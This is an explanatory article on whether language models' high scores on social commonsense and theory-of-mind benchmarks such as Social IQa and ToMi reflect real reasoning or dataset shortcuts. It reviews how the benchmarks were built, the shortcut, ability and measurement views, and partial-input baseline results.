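# Whether high scores on social commonsense benchmarks hide brittle, question-specific reasoning in language models

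## What social commonsense benchmarks ask and how they are built

Social commonsense is everyday knowledge of why people act, how they react and what they are likely to do next. Researchers test language models for it with benchmarks, which are large collections of short questions about ordinary situations. The questions are usually multiple choice, and the score is the share of right answers. A group at the Allen Institute for AI released Social IQa, one of the most widely used benchmarks, in 2019.

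*SOCIAL IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) presents one of its questions as an example of an inference that people make trivially. Tracy accidentally presses against Austin in a small elevator, and the moment is awkward. Why did Tracy do this? The options are to get very close to Austin, to squeeze into the elevator, and to get flirty with Austin. The second is right, but to see that, the reader has to infer that the elevator was crowded, which the text doesn't say. "Accidentally" and "awkward" count against flirting. The first option is harder to dismiss than it looks, because Tracy did get very close to Austin, but that describes what happened rather than Tracy's reason. The wording is also odd, because nobody has a motive for an accident, so the reader must take "this" to mean getting into the elevator rather than pressing against Austin.

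A benchmark item consists of a short situation (the context), a question about it and a set of answer options. The option scored as correct is called the gold answer, and the others are called distractors.

### The events behind the questions

The situations in Social IQa grew out of *ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018), an earlier project by some of the same researchers. *ATOMIC* is a knowledge graph, a network of short phrases joined by labelled links, about the causes and effects of everyday events. The researchers took 24,313 common events from stories, books, Google's phrase counts and the idioms in Wiktionary, and replaced the people with variables, as in "PersonX buys PersonY coffee". They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to answer questions about each event in their own words. The result was 877,108 if-then statements.

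Each statement belongs to one of nine inference dimensions. Six concern PersonX, the main actor: what PersonX intended, what PersonX needed to do beforehand, how one would describe PersonX, how PersonX feels afterwards, what PersonX wants to do next, and what happens to PersonX as a result. The other three concern everyone else involved: how they feel, what they want to do next, and what happens to them.

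ATOMIC can hold many right answers at once. For example, it can record both that someone who drinks coffee may have needed to brew it and that they may have needed to buy it. Sap and colleagues treated the workers' answers as a spread of likely inferences, and when they asked other workers to check a sample, those workers accepted 86.2% of the answers as valid. A multiple-choice test needs a single best answer to each question, so much of the labour in building Social IQa went into turning several likely answers into questions where one option is better than the other two.

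### From an event to an item

Workers first turned an event into a sentence. "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor" became "Alex spilled food all over the floor". In the next task, workers received the sentence and a question that a program had generated from one of the nine dimensions. They added context to the sentence, such as that the spill "made a huge mess", made the question more specific where needed, and wrote two correct answers.

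Social IQa reduces the nine dimensions to six question types by merging questions about the main actor with the matching questions about others. The shares below are calculated from counts that *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) reports for the 1,954 development items, which researchers use to check models before the final test.

| Question type | Example question | An ATOMIC inference of this kind | Share |
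|---|---|---|---|
| Wants | What will Kai want to do next? | X pays Y a compliment, so X will want to chat with Y | 29% |
| Reactions | How would Robin feel afterwards? | X pays Y a compliment, so Y will feel flattered | 21% |
| Descriptions | How would you describe Alex? | X pays Y a compliment, so X is caring | 15% |
| Motivations | Why did Sydney do this? | X pays Y a compliment, so X wanted to be nice | 12% |
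| Needs | What does Remy need to do before this? | X makes Y's coffee, so X needs to put coffee in the filter | 12% |
| Effects | What will happen to Sasha? | X makes Y's coffee, so X gets thanked | 11% |

By the same counts, a little over a quarter of the items ask about somebody other than the main actor.

Good distractors are hard to produce. People who write wrong answers develop habits, such as using more negations or a different emotional tone, and a model can learn these habits instead of the subject. Patterns that the writing process leaves in the items are called annotation artifacts. To limit them, Sap and colleagues used two methods to gather four wrong candidates for each question.

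The workers who wrote the context and the correct answers also wrote two of the four incorrect answers, which were similar to the correct ones in topic, length and style but subtly wrong.

The other two came from a technique the researchers named question-switching. Workers saw the same context with a question from a different but similar ATOMIC dimension, and wrote two correct answers to it. In the example of Alex's spill, the original question is what Alex will want to do next, and the gold answer is to mop up. The switched question is what Alex needed to do before this, and workers answered "have slippery hands" and "get ready to eat". Both answers then became distractors for the original question. They are plausible for Alex, and are wrong only because they describe what came before the spill.

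The advantage of question-switching is that nobody has to write a deliberately false answer. Sap and colleagues used a dictionary that rates words for how positive, intense and dominant they are to check whether the method worked. The question-switching answers differed from the correct answers by at most a tenth of a standard deviation in positivity and dominance, far less than the handwritten wrong answers did. All three kinds of answer were alike in intensity.

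Question-switching also means that the correct option has to fit the question as well as the situation, including the right moment and the right person. BERT-large, a Google language model and the strongest one in the 2019 tests, got both wrong. In one item, Remy gives a hotel concierge the details needed to check in. Asked what Remy will want to do next, the model chose "arrive at a hotel". In another, Alex beats the older and stronger Aubrey at arm wrestling. Asked how Alex would feel, the model picked an answer that suits the loser.

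Some items still contain giveaways. In one, Kai returns a borrowed computer after ordering something on Amazon, and the question is what Kai will want to do next. One distractor is "wanted to save money on shipping". Its past tense shows that it answers a different question, probably one about motive, so a model could rule it out on grammar alone.

To assemble the final items, the researchers picked one correct answer at random and added the two incorrect answers that followed least from it, which lowers the risk that a distractor is also true. Three workers then answered each item, and five workers answered each development and test item in a second round. The researchers dropped items without a majority answer. Agreement among the workers was fairly high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The gold answer to a Social IQa item therefore rests on a majority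 vote, and not everyone accepts the results. A filtered edition from 2026 keeps only about 1,300 of some 2,000 items, according to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026).

The last step was a light round of adversarial filtering. The researchers trained a classifier to spot correct answers by their style, then removed the items it classified easily from the development and test sets. They left the training set alone because filtering it had made no significant difference. The filtering was incomplete, since BERT-large still scored above chance when given only the answer options.

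That left 37,588 items: 33,410 for training, 1,954 for development and 2,224 for the test. All contexts from the same ATOMIC event went into the same set, so no event appears in both training and test. The items are short, with about 14 words in the context, 6 in the question and 4 in each option. Each question has three options, so guessing scores 33.3%.

To measure human performance, Sap and colleagues gave each of 900 development items and 900 test items to three new workers, who agreed with the gold answer 87% of the time on the development items and 84% on the test items. These workers came from the same marketplace as the people whose votes set the gold answers, yet they disagreed with the vote on about one item in seven. A model with a perfect score would agree with the majority more often than these workers did.

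### Tests of who knows what

Another family of benchmarks comes from developmental psychology. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and feelings to others and to use them to explain or predict what they do. In the classic test of this ability, the false-belief test, Sally and Ann are in a room with a ball, a basket and a box. Sally leaves the ball in the basket and goes out. While she is away, Ann moves it to the box. The question is where Sally will look for her ball when she comes back.

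Sally will look for the ball in the basket because she did not see it move to the box. A reader who keeps track only of the ball will wrongly answer "the box." The question is designed so that what is true and what a character believes lead to different answers.

Several datasets in this tradition matter for the evidence on language models:

- **ToMi** (2019) uses a program to produce Sally-and-Ann stories in bulk, with irrelevant events mixed in at random, and asks where an object is, where a character will look for it, and where one character thinks another will look.
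- **Hi-ToM** (2023) stacks the beliefs higher, up to what one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks.
- **FANToM** (2023) replaces the moving object with a conversation that people join and leave, so that some of them miss part of what the others say.
- **OpenToM** (2024) has longer stories whose characters have personalities and preferences, and includes questions about their attitudes as well as about where things are.
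- **ExploreToM** (2024) searches through program-generated story structures for the ones that models get wrong.
- **SimpleToM** (2024) tells two-sentence stories in which a character plainly lacks some piece of information, then asks whether the character is aware of it, what the character will do, and whether that behaviour was reasonable.

Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can track who knows what. ToMi's answers follow from the rule that a character believes an object is where they last saw it, so the program that writes each story can also write the gold answer, without a vote among annotators. Social IQa's questions are about what is plausible. The story about Tracy in the elevator doesn't entail that the elevator was full, so the gold answer depends on most people finding one explanation better than the other two. SimpleToM falls between ToMi and Social IQa. A reader needs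 ordinary knowledge about cans to work out that a shopper carrying a sealed can of chips to the till doesn't know the chips are mouldy.

The two kinds of test also allow different shortcuts. Sap and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a model with enough ToMi examples could in principle reverse-engineer the program that generates the stories. Social IQa's contexts don't come from a program, and the concern there is that a model could rely on which words tend to occur together.

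A model can do well on one kind without doing well on the other. When the same researchers tested GPT-4 in March 2023, it scored 79.3% on a sample of Social IQa items, within ten points of people. On ToMi's questions about what characters believe, it scored 59%, where guessing between the two locations gives 50%. These figures are old, but they are a good reason not to treat a Social IQa score as a measure of theory of mind in general, even though Social IQa's designers describe the two as closely related.

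### How the scores rose

Published scores on Social IQa come from models prepared in different ways. Some models first train on the benchmark's own training items (fine-tuning). Others get only a few solved examples in the prompt (few-shot) or none (zero-shot). A fine-tuned model has had thousands of chances to learn patterns specific to the dataset, so the same score means something rather different for it than for a zero-shot model.

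The first Social IQa scores came from fine-tuning. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 64.5% on the test set in 2019, about 20 points below people. Sap and colleagues estimated from the growth in its accuracy with more training items that it would need nearly a million of them to pass 80%. In March 2021, *UNICORN on RAINBOW* reported a score of 83.2%, about a point below the human test score, for Unicorn, a model with 11 billion parameters trained on Social IQa and five other commonsense datasets.

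Models without that training scored much lower at first. In the 2022 comparison by Sap and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3 reached 55% with 35 solved examples in the prompt, and Google's PaLM reached 73% with no more than five. In March 2023, the researchers added results for newer models, tested without solved examples on 400 random items. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 67.2% and GPT-4 scored 79.3%. They cautioned that, as OpenAI had acknowledged, GPT-4's training data contained some of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests that includes the Social IQa development items. Contamination, the presence of test items in the training data, could therefore explain part of the jump, though nobody outside OpenAI could say how much.

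Reported scores have barely changed since then. Wizwand's *Social Commonsense Question Answering on SIQA*, which collates published results, has March 2026 entries of 79.5% and 80.0% for OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, depending on the prompting method. The most recent score for a named model is 80.1%, for Tencent's Hy4 flash Base in November 2026. LLM Reference's *SocialIQA* leaderboard takes this score from Tencent's own documentation, which lists a rival model at 82.7% on the same benchmark. Hy4 flash has about 220 billion parameters, and Base is the pretrained model before any tuning for conversation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *腾讯Hy4 flash正式开源* (2026).

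An overview on Wizwand lists 89.85% as the best accuracy on Social IQa, above the human scores, but doesn't name a model. The next figure down, 86.9%, is identical to the human score on the development set and may be that score. The strongest models of late 2026 are not among those named here and would probably do somewhat better. Still, a "high" score on Social IQa has for some years meant roughly 80%, which is far above chance and four to seven points below the human scores.

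### Shortcut, brittle, question-specific

According to a task description in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a paper on predicting how models will perform, doing well on Social IQa "implies that models display some social common-sense reasoning ability". Writers often conflate the few terms used to express doubts about that inference.

A **shortcut** is a rule that gives right answers on a dataset without the reasoning the dataset is meant to test. Suppose the workers who wrote a benchmark tended to write unkind distractors, so that the gold answer was usually the nicest of the three options. This tendency would be an annotation artifact. A model could then use the shortcut of always picking the nicest option, without using the story. It would correctly answer that a character returns a lost wallet or comforts a crying child, but it would go wrong when the character was spiteful.

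Performance is **brittle** if it fails after a change that should not matter, or does not adjust to one that should. For example, a model might read that Priya brings soup to a sick neighbour and answer that the neighbour will feel grateful. Its performance is brittle if renaming Priya to Tom changes the answer to "annoyed". It is just as brittle if the model still answers "grateful" when the story adds that the neighbour is allergic to the soup and has told Priya so. Brittleness is a pattern in the answers, and a shortcut is one possible explanation for it. A model that uses no shortcut might still be brittle because it understands the situation only some of the time.

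An ability is **question-specific** if it works for one form of question but not for another that requires the same understanding. For example, Lena hides her brother's birthday present in a cupboard before he gets home. When asked whether he knows the present is there, a model correctly answers no. When asked where he will look if he wants to find a present from her, it answers "in the cupboard", as if he had seen her hide it. The model had already said that he doesn't know the present is there, which is all it needed to answer the second question correctly. It would still get full marks on a benchmark made up only of questions like the first.

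## Three views of what a high score means

Researchers draw three conclusions from scores like these. The shortcut view is that models find the right answers without the reasoning the questions call for. The ability view is that models have some understanding of people but use it unreliably. The measurement view is that existing tests can't distinguish between those two possibilities. Most of the dispute concerns theory of mind rather than Social IQa, and much of it is about what a false-belief test designed for children can show about a language model.

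### The case for shortcuts

Clever Hans was a German horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do sums, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The horse was reacting to small movements that its questioners made without noticing. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) compare language models to the horse. They accept that models have some theory-of-mind ability, but conclude from how it fails that models rely on "shallow heuristics".

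Shapira and colleagues point to similarities among the false-belief stories that the psychologist Michal Kosinski wrote for models. In one, a beer bottle has a wine label. In another, a hard drive full of audio files is labeled "video files". Despite their different topics, the stories match almost clause by clause. In each, a container holds one thing but is labeled as another, and a newcomer who has never seen the container reads the label. Shapira and colleagues also point out that every story in Kosinski's set involved a false belief. A model could therefore answer each question about the newcomer's belief by repeating the label, without working out what anyone had seen.

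Models could use a similar but looser shortcut on Social IQa. People often mention compliments and feeling flattered together. Developers train language models to predict the next word, so the models have very likely learned such pairings, and on the shortcut view these may fully explain the score. Shapira and colleagues also warn against giving models psychological tests designed for people. A psychologist writing a test for children has no reason to account for a test-taker that has processed much of the internet.

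### When one failure is enough

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman proposed two rules for weighing the evidence. One is to start from a strong presumption that a model has no theory of mind. Ullman's reason is that people see minds where there are none. They see faces in clouds and attribute mental states to the wind, so they are likely to make the same mistake about a machine that produces fluent sentences.

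That is a good reason to distrust impressions formed in conversation, but a weaker reason to distrust a benchmark score, because a program can count right answers without relying on anyone's impressions. The bias can still affect what people conclude from the score.

Ullman's other rule is that outlying failures should outweigh average success. He imagines a machine that has supposedly learned to multiply. It answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is still above 99%, but it has probably memorised a table, because a general method for multiplying would have worked on the larger numbers too.

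In the example, memory and multiplication give the same answers to the easy questions, so a hundred correct answers to those favour neither explanation. Only a question for which the explanations predict different answers can help. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model with the ability would answer an altered story correctly 90% of the time, and a model with only a shortcut 10% of the time. One failure then multiplies the odds in favour of the shortcut by nine, and one success does the same for the ability. The failure is strong evidence because the question separates the two explanations, so a success on the same question should count as much, provided that the model did not see the question or a close copy of it in training.

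Ullman is reluctant to go that far. He expects later models to pass his altered stories and argues that one could still deny them theory of mind, partly because a model can learn any published list of hard cases. That is a fair point about published lists, but if it were applied to every success, no test answers could ever overturn the sceptical presumption that models lack theory of mind. Ullman doesn't think theory of mind in machines is impossible, but he wants to judge models by how they arrive at their answers as well as by the answers themselves.

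Failures also differ in what they show about an ability. Many people who can multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. Someone who answers 54,593 instead of 55,593 was multiplying and dropped a carry, while someone who answers 25 was doing something else. A failure is strong evidence against an ability if it recurs, matches the error a shortcut would produce, and occurs on a question that requires only that ability.

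The last condition is the hardest to meet. In one of Ullman's altered stories, Sam finds a see-through bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 answered that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate. A model that copied the label would make this error, but so might one that lacked the knowledge about transparent things that the story requires. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered stories of this kind in small steps and concluded that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Spelling out such implications removes many of the errors, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

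This reply defends the model's theory of mind by conceding a gap in its common sense. A model that doesn't infer that people recognise what they are looking at lacks the kind of everyday knowledge needed to answer Social IQa questions. Ullman also gives a clearer example that doesn't involve transparent plastic. Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box, and GPT-3.5 predicts that Mark himself thinks the cat is in the basket.

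A single wrong answer does not show that a model lacks an ability, because people who have it also make mistakes. People disagree with Social IQa's gold answers on about one item in seven. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) acknowledges that people also do worse on Ullman's altered stories than on the originals, although models do worse still. A weaker form of the rule is still defensible: researchers should compare how often, and in what way, models and people fail on questions chosen to separate the ability from the shortcut.

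### The case for a real but unreliable ability

Kosinski argues for the ability view with a dilemma, which Ullman paraphrases. Kosinski had reported that models passed classic false-belief tests about as well as nine-year-olds, and psychologists take a pass as a sign that a child has theory of mind. Either the tests are valid and models have theory of mind too, or models lack it and psychologists need to rethink what they have been measuring in children. Kosinski accepts that models have it. The argument is appealing because it treats children and models consistently, and it does look suspicious to find fault with a test only once a machine has passed it.

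Ullman replies that the score is only part of the evidence about a child. Children learn from orders of magnitude less input than a model, and there is reason to think they are built differently. People routinely use such background knowledge. For example, they can ignore a recorded "have a nice day" triggered by a sensor, but it would be rude to ignore a person who said it. This reply resolves the dilemma, because the same score can justify a conclusion about children and not about models, but it doesn't show that models lack the ability.

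Following Alan Turing, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) treats behaving as if one had a skill as equivalent to really having it, and leaves aside questions about inner experience. The paper adopts this as a working assumption without arguing for it. One argument for it is that we call a friend tactful without inspecting their brain, so it seems unfair to demand more of a machine.

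A model's behaviour includes its answers to altered stories, so a model that passes the benchmark but gets those wrong doesn't meet the standard of behaving like someone who understands. De Haan and colleagues accept this, and write that Ullman's criticism still makes sense on their terms because a lack of understanding would show in the responses.

In their own experiments, De Haan and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out a chain of thought before answering. These models did better on altered tasks. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to the models finding the correct solution more reliably, rather than to a new form of theory-of-mind reasoning. They also cite research suggesting that this kind of training increases how often a model gives answers it could already produce some of the time. If so, the models already had the ability,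 and the training made them use it more consistently. The improvement is hard for the shortcut view to explain, because a model that repeated labels more consistently would get altered stories wrong more consistently.

The ability view relies on a distinction from linguistics between competence and performance. Competence is an underlying ability, and performance is how much of it shows under particular conditions. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the example of a child who fails a false-belief test because the question is confusingly worded. Similarly, a language model may be unable to answer in the required format and yet assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. Comparisons with people can also be unfair, as when people get instructions and practice trials and models get neither. Hu and colleagues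 note that simpler tasks have revealed some theory of mind in young children who would fail the harder versions.

A defender of the ability view could abuse this distinction by blaming every failure on performance. A convincing defence has to name the obstacle, remove it and show that the model then succeeds, without giving away the answer. Adding "Sam recognises the popcorn" to the story about the bag, for example, more or less gives the answer away.

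Hidden competence is also of little use to people who rely on a model, because what matters to them is how it performs. In *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) argue that psychologists have similarly neglected questions about performance in people, and have looked instead for the most favourable circumstances in which to demonstrate mindreading.

### The case that the tests can't decide

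Hu, Sosa and Ullman trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of "having" theory of mind. When people see what someone does, they infer the person's beliefs or desires. Having theory of mind could mean that a model reaches the same answers as people do, or that it uses the same process to reach them. A long list of right answers may show that the answers match without showing whether the processes do.

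On one account of human mindreading, people have a theory of how mental states lead to actions and run it backwards. In terms of probability,

P(M | A) ∝ P(A | M) × P(M).

A mental state explains an action well if it would have led to the action and was likely in the first place. If Sally walks to the basket to get her ball, an observer infers that she thinks the ball is there, because someone who thought it was in the box would have gone to the box. A model could reach the same conclusion by reasoning this way, by using a different method that works in as many cases, or by recalling a similar story.

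Hu and colleagues compare false-belief tests to the mirror test, in which a researcher marks a child's forehead with a red dot and watches whether the child reaches for their own forehead when they see their reflection. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but that would be no reason to stop using the test with children.

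Scores can overstate or understate a model's social reasoning. Suppose Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom after Anne has gone. A model may correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen merely because forks are usually in kitchens. One of the altered stories, by contrast, uses the word "confusingly" to describe a hard drive's false label. Hu and colleagues suggest that the word leads a reader to expect a confused character, and so to answer wrongly if someone has already told the character what is on the drive. That reader goes wrong by paying attention to how people normally tell stories.

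Hu and colleagues conclude that most of the evidence for theory of mind in models is about matching human answers, while most of the evidence against it is about matching human processes, so both sides can be right. They want tests to focus on the process, but nobody has established which process people use. Van Duijn and colleagues describe three candidates: people apply a folk theory of how minds work, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or do both.

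A high score may also reflect reasoning even if the model doesn't reason the way people do. A pocket calculator doesn't multiply the way a schoolchild does, but it gets 213 × 261 right, which it couldn't do by looking up the answer in a memorised times table. Whether a model's process works on new cases matters more than whether it resembles a person's.

### Predicting and acting

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) instead criticise most benchmarks for testing only prediction. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict other people's behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to theirs. Psychologists seldom need to separate the two, because they can assume that people act on their predictions. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume this about language models.

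Their main example is rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that plays the same move for 100 rounds. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured literal theory of mind by the share of the opponent's moves that a model predicted, and functional theory of mind by its regret, the reward it missed by not playing perfectly:

regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ),

where rₜ is the model's reward in round t and r*ₜ is the reward from the best possible play. Perfect play earns 1 point a round here and random play averages 0, so a model that moves at random has a regret of about 1 per round.

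| Player | Opponent's moves predicted | Regret per round had it acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 predicted nearly every move but played about as well as a random player. The small DeepSeek reasoning model played almost perfectly but predicted badly. These are old models, and the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current ones, but the results show that a good prediction score doesn't guarantee good play, or vice versa.

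It is less clear that the gap has to do with theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues also told Llama 3 which move the opponent was about to make, and it still did worse than the simple learning program, which had to discover the opponent's habit on its own. A player that knows rock is coming but doesn't choose paper has trouble choosing moves, and understanding the opponent better wouldn't fix that.

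Van Duijn and colleagues list three possible reasons for a gap between a model's answers and its actions. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unprompted, or it may represent what the other player will do without connecting this to its own choice. Prompting a model to predict the other player's move before choosing its own has helped in some games, which suggests that models don't always use the abilities they have. In Riemer and colleagues' games, a large gap remained even with this prompting.

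A more recent game depends more on tracking what the other player knows. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026), Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues gave two model players a profession each and asked them to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. If one is a chef and the other a gardener, the words might be "knife", "spade", "herb" and "house". If both players know both professions, "herb" is the natural choice because it suits both. If only the chef knows both, the chef should pick "spade", since the gardener has no reason to think of kitchens. If neither knows the other's profession, "house" is the only word that doesn't depend on a profession.

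Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the 14 models, made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. It struggled when neither player knew the other's profession, unless it was prompted to consider what the other player knew. Most of the other models made the expected choice only 20–30% of the time when the knowledge was one-sided, often because the player in the chef's position didn't account for what the other player didn't know. Rocca and colleagues built the game because they doubt that stories like Sally and Ann can settle the question, since the training data contains so many similar ones.

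### What a valid test requires

Psychologists have also doubted their own tests. In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (2020), Quesque and Rossetti reviewed the classic tasks and found that most don't require anyone to represent another person's mental state. They set two criteria for a valid task, non-merging and mentalizing.

Non-merging means that the task must require respondents to distinguish their own mental state from the other person's. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a TV remote control. If the respondent and the other person both believe that it is on the sofa, the answer "on the sofa" could come from either belief. Mentalizing means that success must not be explainable by a simpler process. For instance, someone who recognises joy from laughter may only be telling one sight from another. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*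 reports that false-belief tests meet both criteria, but tasks in which people recognise mental states from perceptual stimuli do not.

Kim and colleagues designed their benchmark around these criteria. The model gets the whole conversation, including the part that one character missed, so its information differs from the character's. They also wrote wrong answers that share many words with the conversation, so a model that only matches words will tend to choose them.

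Many Social IQa items would fail the non-merging criterion. For example, a reader can explain why Tracy got into the crowded elevator by asking what they would be doing there themselves. Social IQa is therefore a poor test of theory of mind, but this is not a flaw in a test of social commonsense.

Whether a test meets the mentalizing criterion depends on who is taking it. A four-year-old has not memorised thousands of Sally-and-Ann stories, so memory is not a plausible explanation for the child's answer, but it is for a language model's. The same test can therefore be valid for children and invalid for models, which answers Kosinski's dilemma more specifically than saying that children and models differ. If the criterion is taken literally, however, no test could meet it, because a large enough table of memorised answers could pass any test. The criterion becomes usable if it covers only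 the simpler processes that a model could plausibly have picked up in training, which researchers can test for one at a time.

### Where the views part

The three views lead to different predictions on seven factual questions. The measurement view is the hardest to disprove because almost any mixed result fits it. It would be hard to defend if independently written tests of the same ability kept agreeing on which models have it. The predictions in the table are inferences from the arguments above, and individual researchers might word them differently.

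| Question | Shortcut view | Ability view | Measurement view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a model find the answer without understanding the situation? | Yes, and removing the situation or the question lowers the score only a little | On some items, but removing text lowers the score a lot | On enough items that the overall score mixes different kinds of success |
| Are the benchmark's own answers right? | Models agree even with doubtful gold answers, because they have learned the writers' habits | Models' "errors" cluster on items that also divide people | Enough gold answers are doubtful that small differences between high scores mean little |
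| Does training on one set of questions carry over to another? | Hardly, as the gains stay on the dataset used for training | Yes, though unevenly | Mostly where the datasets look alike, which fits either explanation |
| Does a right answer to one question carry over to the next about the same situation? | Only if the same shortcut happens to work for both | Usually, and a prompt can often restore it when it doesn't | Success at predicting and success at acting come apart in both directions |
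| Do answers survive changes to the story? | No, and the errors follow the familiar version of the story | Often, and more so as models become more reliable | People slip too, and many errors come from extra demands in the altered story |
| How do models do on new tests? | Scores fall sharply and recover only once similar items can enter the training data | Scores fall somewhat, and newer models do better even on tests they can't have seen | Different new tests give different verdicts on the same models |
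| What do researchers find inside the model? | Cues such as labels and word pairings drive the answers | The model represents a character's beliefs separately from the facts and uses them to answer | Models with similar scores turn out to work in different ways |

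## Can the answer be found without understanding the situation?

Researchers can check whether a model needs a story to answer questions about it by removing the story. If the score stays well above chance, something in the remaining text must point to the answer. Researchers call a model tested this way a partial-input baseline. On Social IQa, they can remove the context, the question or both. If they remove both, the model sees only three short answer choices.

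The method became popular with natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Models that saw only the second sentence did far better than chance, partly because people tended to use certain words when writing contradictions. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose which part of the input to keep, remove the rest from every training and test item, then train and test a new model on what remains.

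### Removing text from Social IQa

When Sap and colleagues released Social IQa, they tested BERT-large on development items with some of the text removed. The last column below shows how much of the model's above-chance accuracy remained.

| What BERT-large could see | Accuracy | Share of above-chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Context, question and options | 66.0% | 100% |
| Question and options | 52.7% | 59% |
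| Context and options | 52.1% | 57% |
| Options only | 45.5% | 37% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3% | 0% |

For the options alone, the calculation is

(45.5 − 33.3) / (66.0 − 33.3) = 12.2 / 32.7 ≈ 37%.

So a model could achieve more than a third of BERT-large's gain over guessing without knowing what had happened or what the question was. With 1,954 items, the standard error on each score is about one point, so luck can't explain the 45.5%, although it could explain the difference between 52.7% and 52.1%.

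If the options give away the answer on some items and the model guesses blindly on the rest, a score of 45.5% implies giveaways on about 18% of items, not 37%, because blind guessing on the other 82% adds about 27 points. On the same assumption, a model that scores 80% and benefits from every giveaway must still answer about three-quarters of the other items correctly. The clues BERT-large used in the options therefore can't explain most of the scores models get now, though a stronger model might use more clues.

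Sap and colleagues concluded that the task requires reasoning over both the context and the question. The results support the weaker claim that BERT-large used both. Adding only the question to the answer options raised accuracy by 7.2 points, and adding only the context raised it by 6.6. Adding both raised it by 20.5, which is 6.7 more than the separate gains combined. A model that relates the question to the situation would show this kind of extra gain. If the model relied on shortcuts, removing the context, the question, or both should lower accuracy only slightly, but doing so eliminated between 41% and 63% of the above-chance accuracy.

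Sap and colleagues describe removing text "from the input", which could mean that they retrained BERT-large for each row or that they hid text from the model they had already trained. If they only hid the text, a model retrained on the options alone might have scored higher than 45.5%.

### Why an untrained model finds almost nothing

A group led from DeepMind got a very different result with models that had no training on Social IQa. Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Learn Commonsense Knowledge?*, didn't ask the models to pick an option. They calculated how probable each option was as a continuation of the text and counted the most probable one as the model's answer. The score of an option *y* after the text *x* was

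s(y | x) = (1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),

where n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the option. Dividing by n stops long options from losing merely because they are long.

In one item, Tracy takes Jesse's students on a field trip and pays for everyone. The question is how you would describe Tracy, and the options are "giving", "selfish" and "very generous". In the normal test, the model scores "Tracy is very generous" as a continuation of the story. In the answer-only baseline, Li and colleagues left out the story and the question, so the model scored the phrase "very generous" on its own.

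In the first version of the paper, a model with 7 billion parameters scored near chance on Social IQa from the answers alone, and more than ten points higher with the full text. The final version tests six model sizes, which scored between 35.5% and 36.9% from the answers alone. The largest, DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion parameters, scored 36.3% from the answers alone, 50.2% with the context and question, and 57.5% with 64 solved examples added. By the same calculation, the answers alone account for about 18% of Gopher's above-chance accuracy without examples and 12% with them.

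Gopher has over 800 times as many parameters as BERT-large, yet it scored nine points lower from the options alone. Both results can be right because only BERT-large was trained on the dataset. Gopher's score measures whether right answers are more probable English than wrong ones, and on Social IQa they barely are. With training, the test also picks up anything the right answers have in common within the dataset, even if the pattern doesn't hold elsewhere. For example, if the workers who wrote the gold answers happened to use "help" more often than the workers who wrote the distractors, BERT-large could learn this from the training items, which Gopher was not trained on.

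The same gap exists on HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks how a description of an everyday activity continues. Chance is 25%, and Li and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored a little over 51% from the answers alone. *None the wiser?* (Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues, 2021) reports that the language model ALBERT scored 76.2% after training on the answers alone. HellaSwag's designers had used BERT to filter out easy items, and BERT still scored only 36.8% from the answers, but ALBERT and RoBERTa scored much higher. Filtering had removed the clues that BERT could detect and left others. Social IQa's designers also filtered with one classifier, so a newer model trained on its options might well beat 45.5%. Recent benchmarks have the same weakness. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on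 the options alone, did well on held-out items from several popular benchmarks.

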